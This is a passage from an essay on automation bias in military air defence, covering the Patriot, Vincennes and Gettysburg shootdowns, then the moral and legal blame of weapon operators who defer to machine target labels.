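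The precaution gave a person the final decision but no better way to tell whether a track was real. It also meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The tactical director took the track seriously but had not yet decided to shoot. Calling this automation bias would stretch the term, because the director's mistake was about what the machine would do next.

This officer is nevertheless the only person in either Patriot case for whom Hawley reports a proposed punishment. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the finding a clear case of hindsight bias. He writes that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The board identified a specific failure, which is fairer than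 blaming someone for trusting the machine too much, but the charge depends on how quickly the officer could have recognized the evidence and acted on it.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit could get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. By luck, there were no more Iraqi missiles to intercept. If there had been, people might have died because commanders no longer trusted a system that had stopped every previous missile.

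The Defense Science Board proposed giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful because people are very poor at staying alert for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army changed its training after 2003, and instructors now use incidents like these two and teach operators how to query the system's classifications. But training is not much longer than before, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests, especially when events don't follow the script.

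### What Aegis displayed on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Researchers often cite this as the opposite of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, for example, write that the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's combat system, Aegis. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation, published by the U.S. Department of Defense as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that description.

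Aegis combined radar tracks with other data and displayed them to the crew. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Operators had to do that. One of them first labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14 fighter on the large screens. Aegis's measurements were correct, but the crew had entered the wrong identification shown on the screens.

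The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner, an Airbus A300, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About three minutes after takeoff, the ship's identification supervisor saw an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply appeared on a separate display that did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. The supervisor had left the display pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was reported as an F-14 over the ship's internal radio circuits.

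One officer saw the aircraft's altitude slowly rising, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand in acknowledgement. The airliner did not answer the ship's repeated warnings, probably because its pilots were busy with air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. Rogers had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles, but he held his fire when the aircraft came within that distance. In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, who monitored the air tracks, kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired about seven minutes after the ship first detected it.

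Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew reported or remembered:

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Rising throughout, about 12,400 feet just before firing | Falling in the last minute, to 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed just before firing | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Only Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use | Mode II with a code linked to F-14s |
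| Flight path | Inside the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its centre | Veering off into an attack position |

Small readouts at individual consoles showed the correct altitude. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. Rogers's principal adviser on air defence had a readout in front of him, but he passed on the false reports of a descent without looking at it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick glance would have shown the aircraft climbing.

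The recording also shows how unreliable the witnesses' memories were. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Mosier's pilots had similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that were never there. Navy medical officers suggested that the tactical information coordinator, already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The public also heard the false version first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal air corridor. Some of the later confusion may have started with his account.

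### Was it undertrust?

Fogarty's opinion supports the usual reading. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. Aegis had better evidence than the people around Rogers, and they acted against it, so in that sense the crew relied on Aegis too little.

Flight 655 is still a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis did not recommend anything the crew could reject, and the adviser did not distrust his readout. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and he deferred to reports from colleagues he had worked with and thought reliable, much as an operator with automation bias defers to a machine.

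The chain of errors also began with too much trust in an instrument. The identification supervisor accepted the Mode II reply as the airliner's when it belonged to something else. The tactical information coordinator checked the identification with another IFF query, which correctly returned only Mode III, but still believed the aircraft was an F-14. These errors, and the crew's failure to look at another reading, all occurred within seven minutes.

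The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and had much the same data as the Vincennes, but some of its crew thought that the aircraft was an airliner. The frigate's captain judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was not emitting radar signals, partly because of how earlier flights had behaved, and partly because F-14s were not much use against ships. The last reason would have applied even if the aircraft had been a fighter. These judgments weaken the claim that any crew would have made the same mistake as the Vincennes, although the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes.

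The base rate helps explain the judgement of the captain of the Sides. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew could easily learn from this that the aircraft they challenged were usually military. The important question, though, was whether the aircraft would attack. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, but Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April, and the crew of the Vincennes were in another battle that morning.

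Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had acted correctly on what he knew, but sent the air-defence adviser a formally "non-punitive" letter of censure for not ensuring that his information was accurate. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the letter on Crowe's recommendation, which left nobody with even a private reprimand. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* had reported from leaks that the operators would take the blame rather than Aegis, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci announced changes to the displays as well as psychological testing for Aegis operators.

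Crist thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and Rogers had little time left and many other reasons for suspicion. Crist's view is more convincing. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and the only officer known to have suggested that this one might be an airliner did so after watching its altitude rise. Even if a correct report would not have changed the outcome, the adviser failed to make an easy check before giving his captain information that would help him decide whether to kill.

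### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, also equipped with Aegis, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The ship's IFF and the data link that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that "expectation and false belief" that both were working contributed to the error. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. This resembles automation complacency more than automation bias, since the crew had already assumed that the equipment worked when they made the decision. Their assumption is also harder to excuse than the Patriot crew's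 reliance on IFF, because the Gettysburg's equipment had failed repeatedly, whereas the Tornado's fault was hidden. But reports of the Gettysburg's faults had not been passed properly up the chain of command, and some of the software problems affected other ships as well.

The investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible but added that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents his departure the following month as an ordinary handover, and the Navy has not said whether it was a punishment. A senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* said there had been "accountability actions" against all the operators involved. The Navy has not published these actions, which could range from making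 someone requalify for watch duty to administrative proceedings under military law. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

### Which checks are due

The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Crowe wrote of the Vincennes that "given what was in his mind at the time", Rogers had no other prudent course. The Gettysburg investigators judged their captain's decision by "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have been judged much more harshly by that standard, because correct altitude data was on consoles all around him. The Gettysburg captain could have cited his honest belief that the aircraft were missiles if Crowe's standard had applied to him.

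Whether automation bias is an excuse depends almost entirely on which of these standards is used. The bias narrows what operators have in mind, so judging them only by that would excuse almost anyone who had it. But investigators with recordings and several months can usually find some indication that the operators missed, so judging them by everything available would excuse almost no one. The fairest standard is between the two, judging operators by the information they had a duty to look at.

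Someone has to define that duty before the event. If armed forces blame operators both for trusting a label that turns out to be wrong and for doubting one that turns out to be right, operators can't avoid blame by always trusting the machine or always doubting it. Rogers knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and Fogarty lists that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. A captain who expects to be judged only by the outcome has reason to prefer whichever mistake is less likely to kill his own crew.

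These incidents suggest that each check on a fair list should use evidence that did not already go into the label, which rules out the Patriot crew's IFF query. It must also fit into the time available, as a glance at an altitude readout does even in the last minute. Operators need to know beforehand which result should stop them from firing; the officers on the Vincennes never agreed on what a climbing aircraft would have meant. Crews should do some checks well before the decision to fire. The Gettysburg's crew, for example, could have checked when they came on watch whether the IFF was working.

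An operator who completes the list and fires on a false label has made a mistake but has not failed in that duty. The same is true of an operator who holds fire because a check gave the wrong answer and then lets a real missile through. Unless operators are protected in both cases, the list would only give investigators more ways to find fault with them.

The military specified several such checks only after people had died. Crowe wrote that the officers coordinating air defence should confirm important reports, such as a descending altitude, particularly just before the captain fires. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off. Patriot instructors began to teach crews how to question a classification. The crew that shot down the Tornado had not been taught this, so it would be unfair to blame them for not doing it. A Patriot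 operator who has been taught to question a classification, and who fires without doing so when there was time, has a much weaker excuse.

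## The moral argument: an untrained, a trained and a forewarned operator

Most people would agree that an operator who has learned to question the machine has a weaker excuse than one who has not. The reason is harder to explain, because both may have the same bias and make the same mistake. An invented case in which only the operator's knowledge varies helps explain the difference.

A naval base uses a decision-support system to detect drone boats, which carry explosives and no crew. One night the system labels a small boat a drone and proposes firing on it. The operator has 90 seconds to approve or reject the proposal, and can open the thermal camera image in about ten seconds. The operator approves, and the system fires on what turns out to be a fishing boat, killing two people.

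Suppose that any of three operators could have been on duty that night:

- The untrained operator has never heard of automation bias and does not open the camera.
- The trained operator has taken a course that explained the bias and urged operators to look at other evidence before approving, but does not open the camera either.
- The forewarned operator has taken the same course, opens the camera, sees two warm shapes in the boat and approves anyway.

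None of them wants to harm fishermen, and each thinks the boat is probably a drone.

### The argument for excuse

The case for excusing the untrained and trained operators runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a wrong only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. Most competent people in this role follow the machine when it is wrong.
3. Training makes them do so less often but does not stop them.
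4. So neither operator had a fair opportunity to avoid killing the fishermen, and it would be unfair to blame them.

The first premise has strong support. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, argue that blame and punishment both presuppose such an opportunity. On their account, people must be able to recognize reasons and act on them, and their situation must leave them free to do so. A serious threat, for example, might take away that freedom. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had earlier proposed a similar test for punishment. In a passage quoted in Greenberg's *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, he requires offenders to have had normal physical and mental capacities for obeying the law and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities".

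The second premise is too strong as a general claim, since error rates in the experiments ranged from about one in twelve among the West Point cadets to nearly all of the pilots given the false fire warning. Even with "many" in place of "most", the argument would still have a larger gap, because it assumes that if most competent people fail to do something, any one of them lacked a fair opportunity to do it.

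Brink rejects that assumption in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 62.5% of participants gave another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Brink points out that this result doesn't show whether they could have refused. In variations of the experiment, the share giving the maximum shock fell to 30% when participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate, and to 20% when the experimenter gave instructions from outside the room. When participants chose the voltage themselves, 95% refused to go past the point where the victim protested. Brink takes these results as evidence that most of the obedient participants could have refused.

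His test is whether a person would regularly have acted well in circumstances only modestly different from the actual ones. The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Skitka's students made fewer errors after a warning, and Mosier's pilots did better when they were not rushed, so people can resist the bias. But the warned students still obeyed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, too many to count as regularly acting well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also list automation bias among the things that may leave a person psychologically unable to intervene.

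A group's error rate is weak evidence about any one member. In Skitka's earlier experiment, the students with an aid obeyed 65% of its six wrong instructions. If every student had the same 65% chance of obeying each wrong instruction, regardless of how they responded to the others, about 7.5% would have obeyed all six, but 23% did. Resisting the aid was probably much harder than average for some students and much easier for others. Brink accepts other people's behaviour as evidence about what someone could have done, but only until better evidence about that person is available.

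Even an operator's own error rate would not show what the operator could have done that night. Brink borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a putt he could have made. An operator who opens the camera for nine boats but not for the tenth is in much the same position.

The operator's history would be better evidence of incapacity. In Hart's view, we can rightly say that people could not have helped it if we know that their memory or another faculty was defective, or that repeated instruction had failed. A navy could collect such evidence by planting false labels in exercises. An operator who missed every one despite retraining would have a real claim to be excused, but someone would then have to explain why that operator was still on duty. Schieman makes a similar point in *The Soldier's Share* about a US soldier who murdered an Iraqi family. The soldier's superiors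 were also to blame because they had kept him in his job despite overwhelming evidence that he was unfit for it, but their blame did not reduce his.

Defenders of the excuse could stop claiming incapacity and argue instead that it is unreasonable to expect more of operators than ordinary people can manage. The law sometimes reasons this way. Brink notes that the Model Penal Code excuses a person who gives in to a threat that someone of "reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. But that excuse is for people whose alternatives were all terrible, and the operator could have opened the camera, which would have taken only ten of the 90 seconds.

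An operator's surroundings could be a better excuse than automation bias. The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue for excusing a wide range of wartime wrongs, partly because military training teaches deference to authority and partly because noise, exhaustion and grief distort judgement in combat. Brink accepts much of this for soldiers in the heat of battle, but not for soldiers away from the fighting, and adds that military training also teaches restraint. With or without automation bias, an operator has much more of this excuse in the middle of an attack on the base than when rested and in a quiet control room, where little of it applies apart from the time limit.

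Brink also treats excuse as a matter of degree. Someone whose judgement was impaired, but not badly enough for a full excuse, can receive a lighter punishment, or formal criticism with no punishment. The argument supports little more than this for the trained operator. Automation bias made the mistake easier to make, which is a reason for some leniency, but nothing in the case suggests that the operator could not have avoided it.

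### The argument for aggravation

The argument for blaming the trained operator more heavily is that the course warned them about the bias, they accepted the job voluntarily, and they were deciding whether to kill.

Philosophers have debated how notice affects blame for implicit bias, meaning automatic negative associations with a social group that people may not know they have. In *Who's Responsible for This?*, Washington and Kelly imagine two people who serve on hiring committees, one in 1980 and the other in 2014. Both sincerely believe in racial equality, but they have the same implicit racial bias without knowing it, and both help to reject well-qualified applicants who are not white. In 1980 nobody had done the research on implicit bias. The person in 2014 has vaguely heard of the research but has never looked into it, and Washington and Kelly consider that person much more blameworthy.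 They argue that ignorance usually excuses people, but not when they are responsible for it, like a doctor who has not kept up with new treatments.

The two committee members resemble the trained and untrained operators, and the comparison supports the intuition that notice matters. But Washington and Kelly also hold that knowledge can count against a person who lacks it, if it is available and the person's role makes it relevant. Researchers have published on automation bias for decades, so by this standard the untrained operator might be nearly as much at fault as the trained one.

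That seems too harsh. Doctors are expected to follow research in their field, but a junior sailor learns what the navy teaches. The people who plan the training have a much stronger duty to know about automation bias than the sailor does. Holroyd (2015), in *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions*, rejects Washington and Kelly's condition and asks whether the failure to know was culpable. The untrained operator's failure to know about automation bias probably was not culpable.

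The untrained and trained operators had equal abilities and the same camera, but a theory based on fair opportunity can still distinguish them. People who do not know that a precaution is needed have less opportunity to take it, even if they are able to. At least in this case, that is a reply to Husak (2025), who argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that Brink's theory cannot account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong.

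Accepting the job adds less to an operator's fault than it may seem. Washington and Kelly give the example of a student who, by signing up for a course, takes on a duty to know when the exam is. Someone who accepts a post at a weapon console likewise takes on its duties, but accepting a duty does not create the ability to perform it. Agreeing to operate the console can commit a person to opening a camera, but not to being free of a bias that even experienced professionals have. Conscripts have not agreed even to operate the console, and few volunteers choose which system they will operate.

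Of the three facts, the gravity of killing matters most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that of every 1,000 boats labelled as drones, 950 are drones and 50 are fishing boats. The camera shows warm shapes in 45 of the fishing boats and, because of their hot engines, in 95 of the drones.

| Camera picture | Drones | Fishing boats | Chance that the boat is a drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm shapes | 95 | 45 | 95 / 140, about 68% |
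| No warm shapes | 855 | 5 | 855 / 860, about 99% |

Opening the camera for all 1,000 boats would take less than three hours in total and would give operators a reason to hold fire on 45 of the 50 fishing boats. That is very little effort when lives are at stake, and operators can see this without a course in psychology. The gravity of killing gives the untrained operator the same reason to look, so it raises the standard for everyone and does not explain why the trained operator should be blamed more.

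The relevant difference between the two is therefore notice of the bias, and knowing about a bias in general does not let people detect it while it is affecting them. The trained operator sees the label and believes that the boat is a drone. That belief feels the same whether the label is right, as it is 95% of the time, or wrong. Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, quotes the philosopher Jennifer Saul, who argues that people who learn they are probably biased "do not instantly become able to control their biases". Washington and Kelly agree with her. Levy (2016), in *Leverhulme Lecture 2*, argues that in many circumstances people lack the control over their implicit biases that they would need to be responsible for the resulting actions.

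People sometimes notice that they are biased. In one experiment Holroyd describes, 64% of participants were aware that they had given biased responses in a test of racial associations, and 37% of those who noticed blamed their own negative attitudes. However, the test was designed to bring out biased responses, and Holroyd doubts that the finding applies elsewhere. A wrong label on a console gives an operator even less to notice. Trying hard not to be biased is a poor strategy because, Holroyd reports, people can suppress an implicit bias for a while, but it often returns more strongly when they stop.

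Holroyd's own position is more useful for judging the trained operator. She distinguishes between having a bias, being influenced by it, and responding to the knowledge that one probably has it. She also argues that responsibility does not require immediate control. People cannot learn a foreign language or the piano on the spot, but they can practise, and we hold them responsible for many things they control only in this slower way. The trained operator could not switch off the bias during those 90 seconds, but could have prepared for it at any time since the course.

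An operator can prepare with a plan that ties an action to a cue, such as "when the system labels a boat, I open the camera". Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. Holroyd describes an experiment in which they almost entirely removed the effect of a bias about Muslims on a laboratory test, though she is cautious about whether they would work as well in everyday life. Such plans should suit an operator's task relatively well, because it is simple and repetitive.

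The comparison with implicit bias probably exaggerates the trained operator's fault in some respects. A hiring committee has days to decide and can remove the names from applications before reading them, whereas the operator has 90 seconds and sees the label first. The machine's label is also usually good evidence that a boat is a drone, while an applicant's race is never a good reason to reject them. Training aggravates the fault only to the extent that it gave the operator a realistic way to prepare and the operator did not take it.

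### Deferring without looking, and deferring after looking

The forewarned operator looked for contrary evidence and saw some, whereas the untrained and trained operators never looked. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article by three researchers at Delft University of Technology, gives the most detailed account of why that difference might matter. In its terms, the two operators who never looked show weak automation bias, and the forewarned operator shows the strong kind. The article treats weak bias as negligence, a culpable failure to take the care the situation demands. It treats strong bias as deference, in which people give the machine's judgement more authority than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

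Both kinds require evidence that the operator could have used. According to the article, information somewhere in the system does not count if the design or the workload made it too hard to reach. The operator must also have been able to recognize it as contrary evidence with "optimal cognitive effort" and the expertise that goes with the role. Requiring expertise is sensible, but "optimal" effort is too high a standard for blame. Hardly anyone works at their best through a whole night watch, so "reasonable" effort would be fairer. The thermal picture counts as usable evidence under either standard.

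A sceptic might doubt that strong bias exists, because people who defer after seeing contrary evidence may have sensibly concluded that the machine is more likely to be right than they are. This objection is serious because, according to the table above, the forewarned operator should still think it 68% likely that the boat is a drone after seeing warm shapes.

The Delft researchers reply that trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's real performance warrants, however unsure of themselves people may be. They give the example of a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to an AI system that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of irregular income. Deferring is clearly a mistake here, because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system about this applicant.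 The example also suggests that a good course would teach operators the specific errors a system makes, such as confusing fishing boats with drones, because a general warning that people trust machines too much gives them no reason to doubt one label more than another.

The experimental evidence for strong bias is less convincing than the example. The article relies partly on a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. They abandoned their own assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which made the estimate worse in 38 and better in 29. The Delft researchers count the 38 as strong automation bias. But this judges the decision to switch by its outcome, a method Guo and colleagues criticize. And if switching had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The figures do not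 show that the experts were wrong to defer as often as they did. The study's result on time pressure is more worrying for weapons. Experts under pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it, their estimates were further off.

A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues gives stronger support. Participants first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6% cooperated when they received no advice, but 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Many of these participants acted against a view they had already formed from the evidence because of where the advice came from.

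The forewarned operator need not have been irrational in that way to be at fault. Given the machine's record, it was reasonable to believe that the boat was probably a drone, but it was not reasonable to fire without finding out more. The warm shapes had raised the chance of killing fishermen from 5% to about 32%, and the operator had more than a minute left to zoom in, hail the boat or ask a lookout. This fits the Delft article's account of the operator's duty, which is that people who decide whether to kill must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the particular case. "The system is usually right" is not enough when some of those facts suggest that it is wrong.

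The article also argues that strong bias undermines the operator's autonomy. People who act against their own judgement, or who go on trusting a system however often it fails, are not fully governing themselves. Employers can make this worse by requiring staff to justify every departure from the machine's advice, until they stop seeing themselves as entitled to disagree. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the operator failed in a duty, because people who are less in control of their actions are normally less to blame for them. If a navy has taught its operators that their own judgement does not count, their deference may be more disturbing than ordinary carelessness but less blameworthy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* is better read as explaining why strong bias is bad than as showing that it makes operators guiltier.

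Whether strong bias is more blameworthy depends on what happened when the operator looked at the camera picture. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make this kind of error weigh the contrary information and discount it, or hardly take it in. If the forewarned operator looked at the shapes without registering them, the fault is close to the trained operator's, and perhaps smaller, since the forewarned operator at least tried to check. A forewarned operator who noticed the shapes, thought they might be people and fired with a minute to spare is more to blame than either of the other two, having had the best opportunity to avoid the deaths and knowingly taken the risk. If the operator was sure that they were people, automation bias has little bearing on the blame.

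This ranking gives operators a reason to leave the camera closed if they expect more blame for looking and getting it wrong than for never looking. A navy can remove that incentive only by treating the failure to look as a serious fault in its own right.

### Blaming the operator for the skipped check

This suggests that deferring to the machine neither excuses nor aggravates the operator's fault. Operators are to blame for skipping a check they could have done, even though they are not to blame for having automation bias.

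Its main advantage is that operators can certainly do what it requires. Greenberg discusses a related idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that each person has a "domain of secure competence", the actions they can perform easily and reliably. Raz's example is a driver who forgets to check the brakes and runs into the car in front. The driver could not stop in time, but is responsible for the crash because checking the brakes was well within their competence. Opening a camera is within the operator's domain in the same way, while detecting a bias in the middle of a decision is not. Brink's test also becomes easier to apply. Even people who know about the bias often fail to resist it, but anyone fit to operate the console can open the camera practically every time.

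The check is also easier to prove, because the console's log probably shows whether the operator opened the camera. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observes that the law is more cautious about excuses based on a loss of self-control than about those based on a lack of knowledge, partly because it has to rely more on what the accused say about themselves. An investigator who asks whether automation bias overcame an operator has the same problem.

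One objection is that the bias causes operators to skip the check. Looking at the camera seems pointless to someone who trusts the label, so blaming operators for not looking may amount to blaming them for the bias. Skitka's order to check did not work, which supports the objection somewhat, though some of the students may have looked without taking in what they saw. But a routine check does not depend on feeling doubt. Pilots run through a checklist before take-off even when they are sure that the aircraft is fine. The objection does show that a navy cannot create a fair duty to check just by mentioning it in a lecture. It has to drill the check until seeing the label prompts operators to open the camera.

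Greenberg develops another objection, drawn from the legal scholar Andrew Simester, that failing to use an ability does not always reflect badly on a person. Suppose the trained operator spent the 90 seconds warning people on the pier by radio and forgot to check the camera, while a colleague on another night skipped the check out of boredom. Both could have looked, but only the bored operator showed too little concern for whoever might be on the boat. Greenberg concludes that a failure deserves blame only if it also shows ill will or insufficient good will. This is persuasive, and it means investigators should ask what the operator was doing instead of checking. That makes fault a little harder to prove, though radio recordings and console logs would help.

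Wood and Rebera would probably think the position relies too much on rules. They argue that good judgement cannot be fully written down, and that armed forces should rely on the trained judgement and character of the people who use opaque AI systems. Suppose the fishermen had fired a distress flare and no checklist mentioned flares. An operator who ignored it because the required checks were complete would deserve severe blame, so a list of checks can only be a minimum. But it would be unfair to blame operators for missing subtle signs that an expert might have caught, so an unlisted sign should count against them only if almost anyone would have seen it as a reason to stop. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a resource that can run out, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

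On this view, the trained operator is at fault for not opening the camera, unless something more urgent prevented it. The forewarned operator did check, so the duty has to include acting on the result. Drone boats carry no crew, so two warm shapes should have been enough to delay firing.

The untrained operator is the hardest to judge. If the navy had taught its operators that the label was sufficient, as the US Army in effect taught its Patriot crews, most of the blame belongs to those who designed the training. The operator might still feel terrible, like the truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own in Bernard Williams's example, which Brink and Nelkin discuss. That feeling is appropriate, but it is not guilt. If the navy had said nothing either way, the untrained operator shares some of the blame, because no one needs special training to realize that they should look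 before killing someone. Ignorance of automation bias is then a weak excuse, and the short time and the system's good record are better ones.

The Delft researchers recommend design features that help operators check. One is a "reflection machine", which prompts them to think again about a decision. Another is a "defeater", a signal from the system that its own output may be unreliable. They recommend these for tasks without severe time pressure, so 90 seconds may be too short for much reflection. A defeater protects the people in the boat, but it also takes away part of the operator's excuse. Once the console has shown that the label is doubtful, a trained operator who approves without looking is in nearly the same position as the forewarned operator.

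Luck affects whether these faults come to light. If 5% of labelled boats are fishing boats, an operator who never opens the camera has about a 64% chance of approving fire on at least one of them in the first 20 decisions. The operator is just as careless when the boat turns out to be a drone, but nobody investigates those decisions. Washington and Kelly hold that the doctor who fails to keep up is responsible both for that failure and for each patient it harms, and by the same reasoning the trained operator is responsible for the fishermen's deaths as well as the carelessness. But supervisors who read the logs could have discovered the careless habit before anyone died.

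What other operators do does matter here. If nobody on the watch ever opened the camera, and the supervisors knew and let it continue, that would show that the navy did not really require the check, whatever operators were taught on the course. The trained operator would then deserve less blame, and the supervisors much more. It would still not show that the trained operator was unable to open the camera.

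## The criminal law: an operator approves a strike on a civilian car

An operator who skips an easy check and kills civilians may deserve blame, but skipping the check is not in itself a war crime. The laws of war oblige attackers to verify their targets and to suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that two central treaties on war crimes, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, do not make a breach of these duties a crime. Prosecutors would have to charge the operator with something else, such as attacking civilians, and prove what the operator knew or intended.

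Coco tests the law on a hypothetical case. A drone patrols part of a war zone, looking for targets that nobody has scheduled for attack, and mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. In one version, the drone needs its operator's permission to fire, and the operator gives it. In the other, the drone begins the attack itself, and the operator has a chance to stop it but does not.

A trusting operator believes the label and never considers that it might be wrong. A doubting operator thinks the car may be civilian but lets the attack go ahead anyway. Automation bias could affect either operator, but it explains the trusting operator's decision much better.

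### Approving an attack and failing to stop one

To convict an operator of attacking civilians, the prosecution must first show that the operator directed an attack. Coco is willing to assume that approving a drone's choice of target and supervising it both count, but it is much less certain that supervising does.

Bo explains why. The treaties describe these crimes as positive acts, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and Additional Protocol I obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute has no such general rule. Its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

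Even where the law punishes omissions, the operator must have had a duty to act. Bo suggests the duty to suspend an unlawful attack, which arguably applies to people who carry out attacks as well as those who plan them. But this duty fits the doubting operator better than the trusting one, who suspects nothing. The duty to verify targets would fit the trusting operator's failure better, but it applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and someone who merely watches a drone may not have decided anything.

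The operator must also have been able to stop the attack. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), also by Bo, treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop the weapon as a precondition for this kind of liability in at least some situations. An operator with two seconds to react would probably not meet that condition. Armed forces choose whether a system waits for approval, and this choice may determine whether an operator's deference can be a crime. The rest of the analysis assumes that the operator approved the attack.

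### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. Intent requires that the person meant to do the act, and either meant to cause the result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a circumstance means being aware that it exists.

The crime in Article 8(2)(b)(i) is intentionally attacking civilians. The Elements of Crimes, a companion document that the ICC uses to interpret the Statute, require that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The trusting operator intended to destroy an enemy vehicle and did not know that civilians were in it. Coco concludes that a failure to recognize the machine's error will usually rule out both knowledge and intent.

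The doubting operator would probably be acquitted too. In 2009, ICC judges deciding whether to send Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial held that a person must be almost certain that a consequence will follow. This excludes *dolus eventualis*, a standard in some legal systems that covers people who foresee that harm may result, do not want it, and go ahead anyway. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga. Bo notes that opinions on this still differ. If the strict reading is right, an operator who fires while thinking there is a 30% chance that the car is full of civilians has not committed the crime of attacking civilians.

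Automation bias therefore makes less difference under the Rome Statute than one might expect. It explains why the trusting operator lacked the required knowledge, but an unbiased operator who recklessly risked killing civilians would also lack it.

Prosecutors can narrow this gap by showing that the attack was indiscriminate, which the ICC treated as evidence of intent to hit civilians in the cases of Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda. Coco adds that the defendant must at least have known that civilians were in the area. An operator who approved every label on a road crowded with refugees would be more exposed to this argument than one who approved a single label in the desert. But an operator who accepted one label for one vehicle can reply that the attack had a specific military target, even though the label was wrong.

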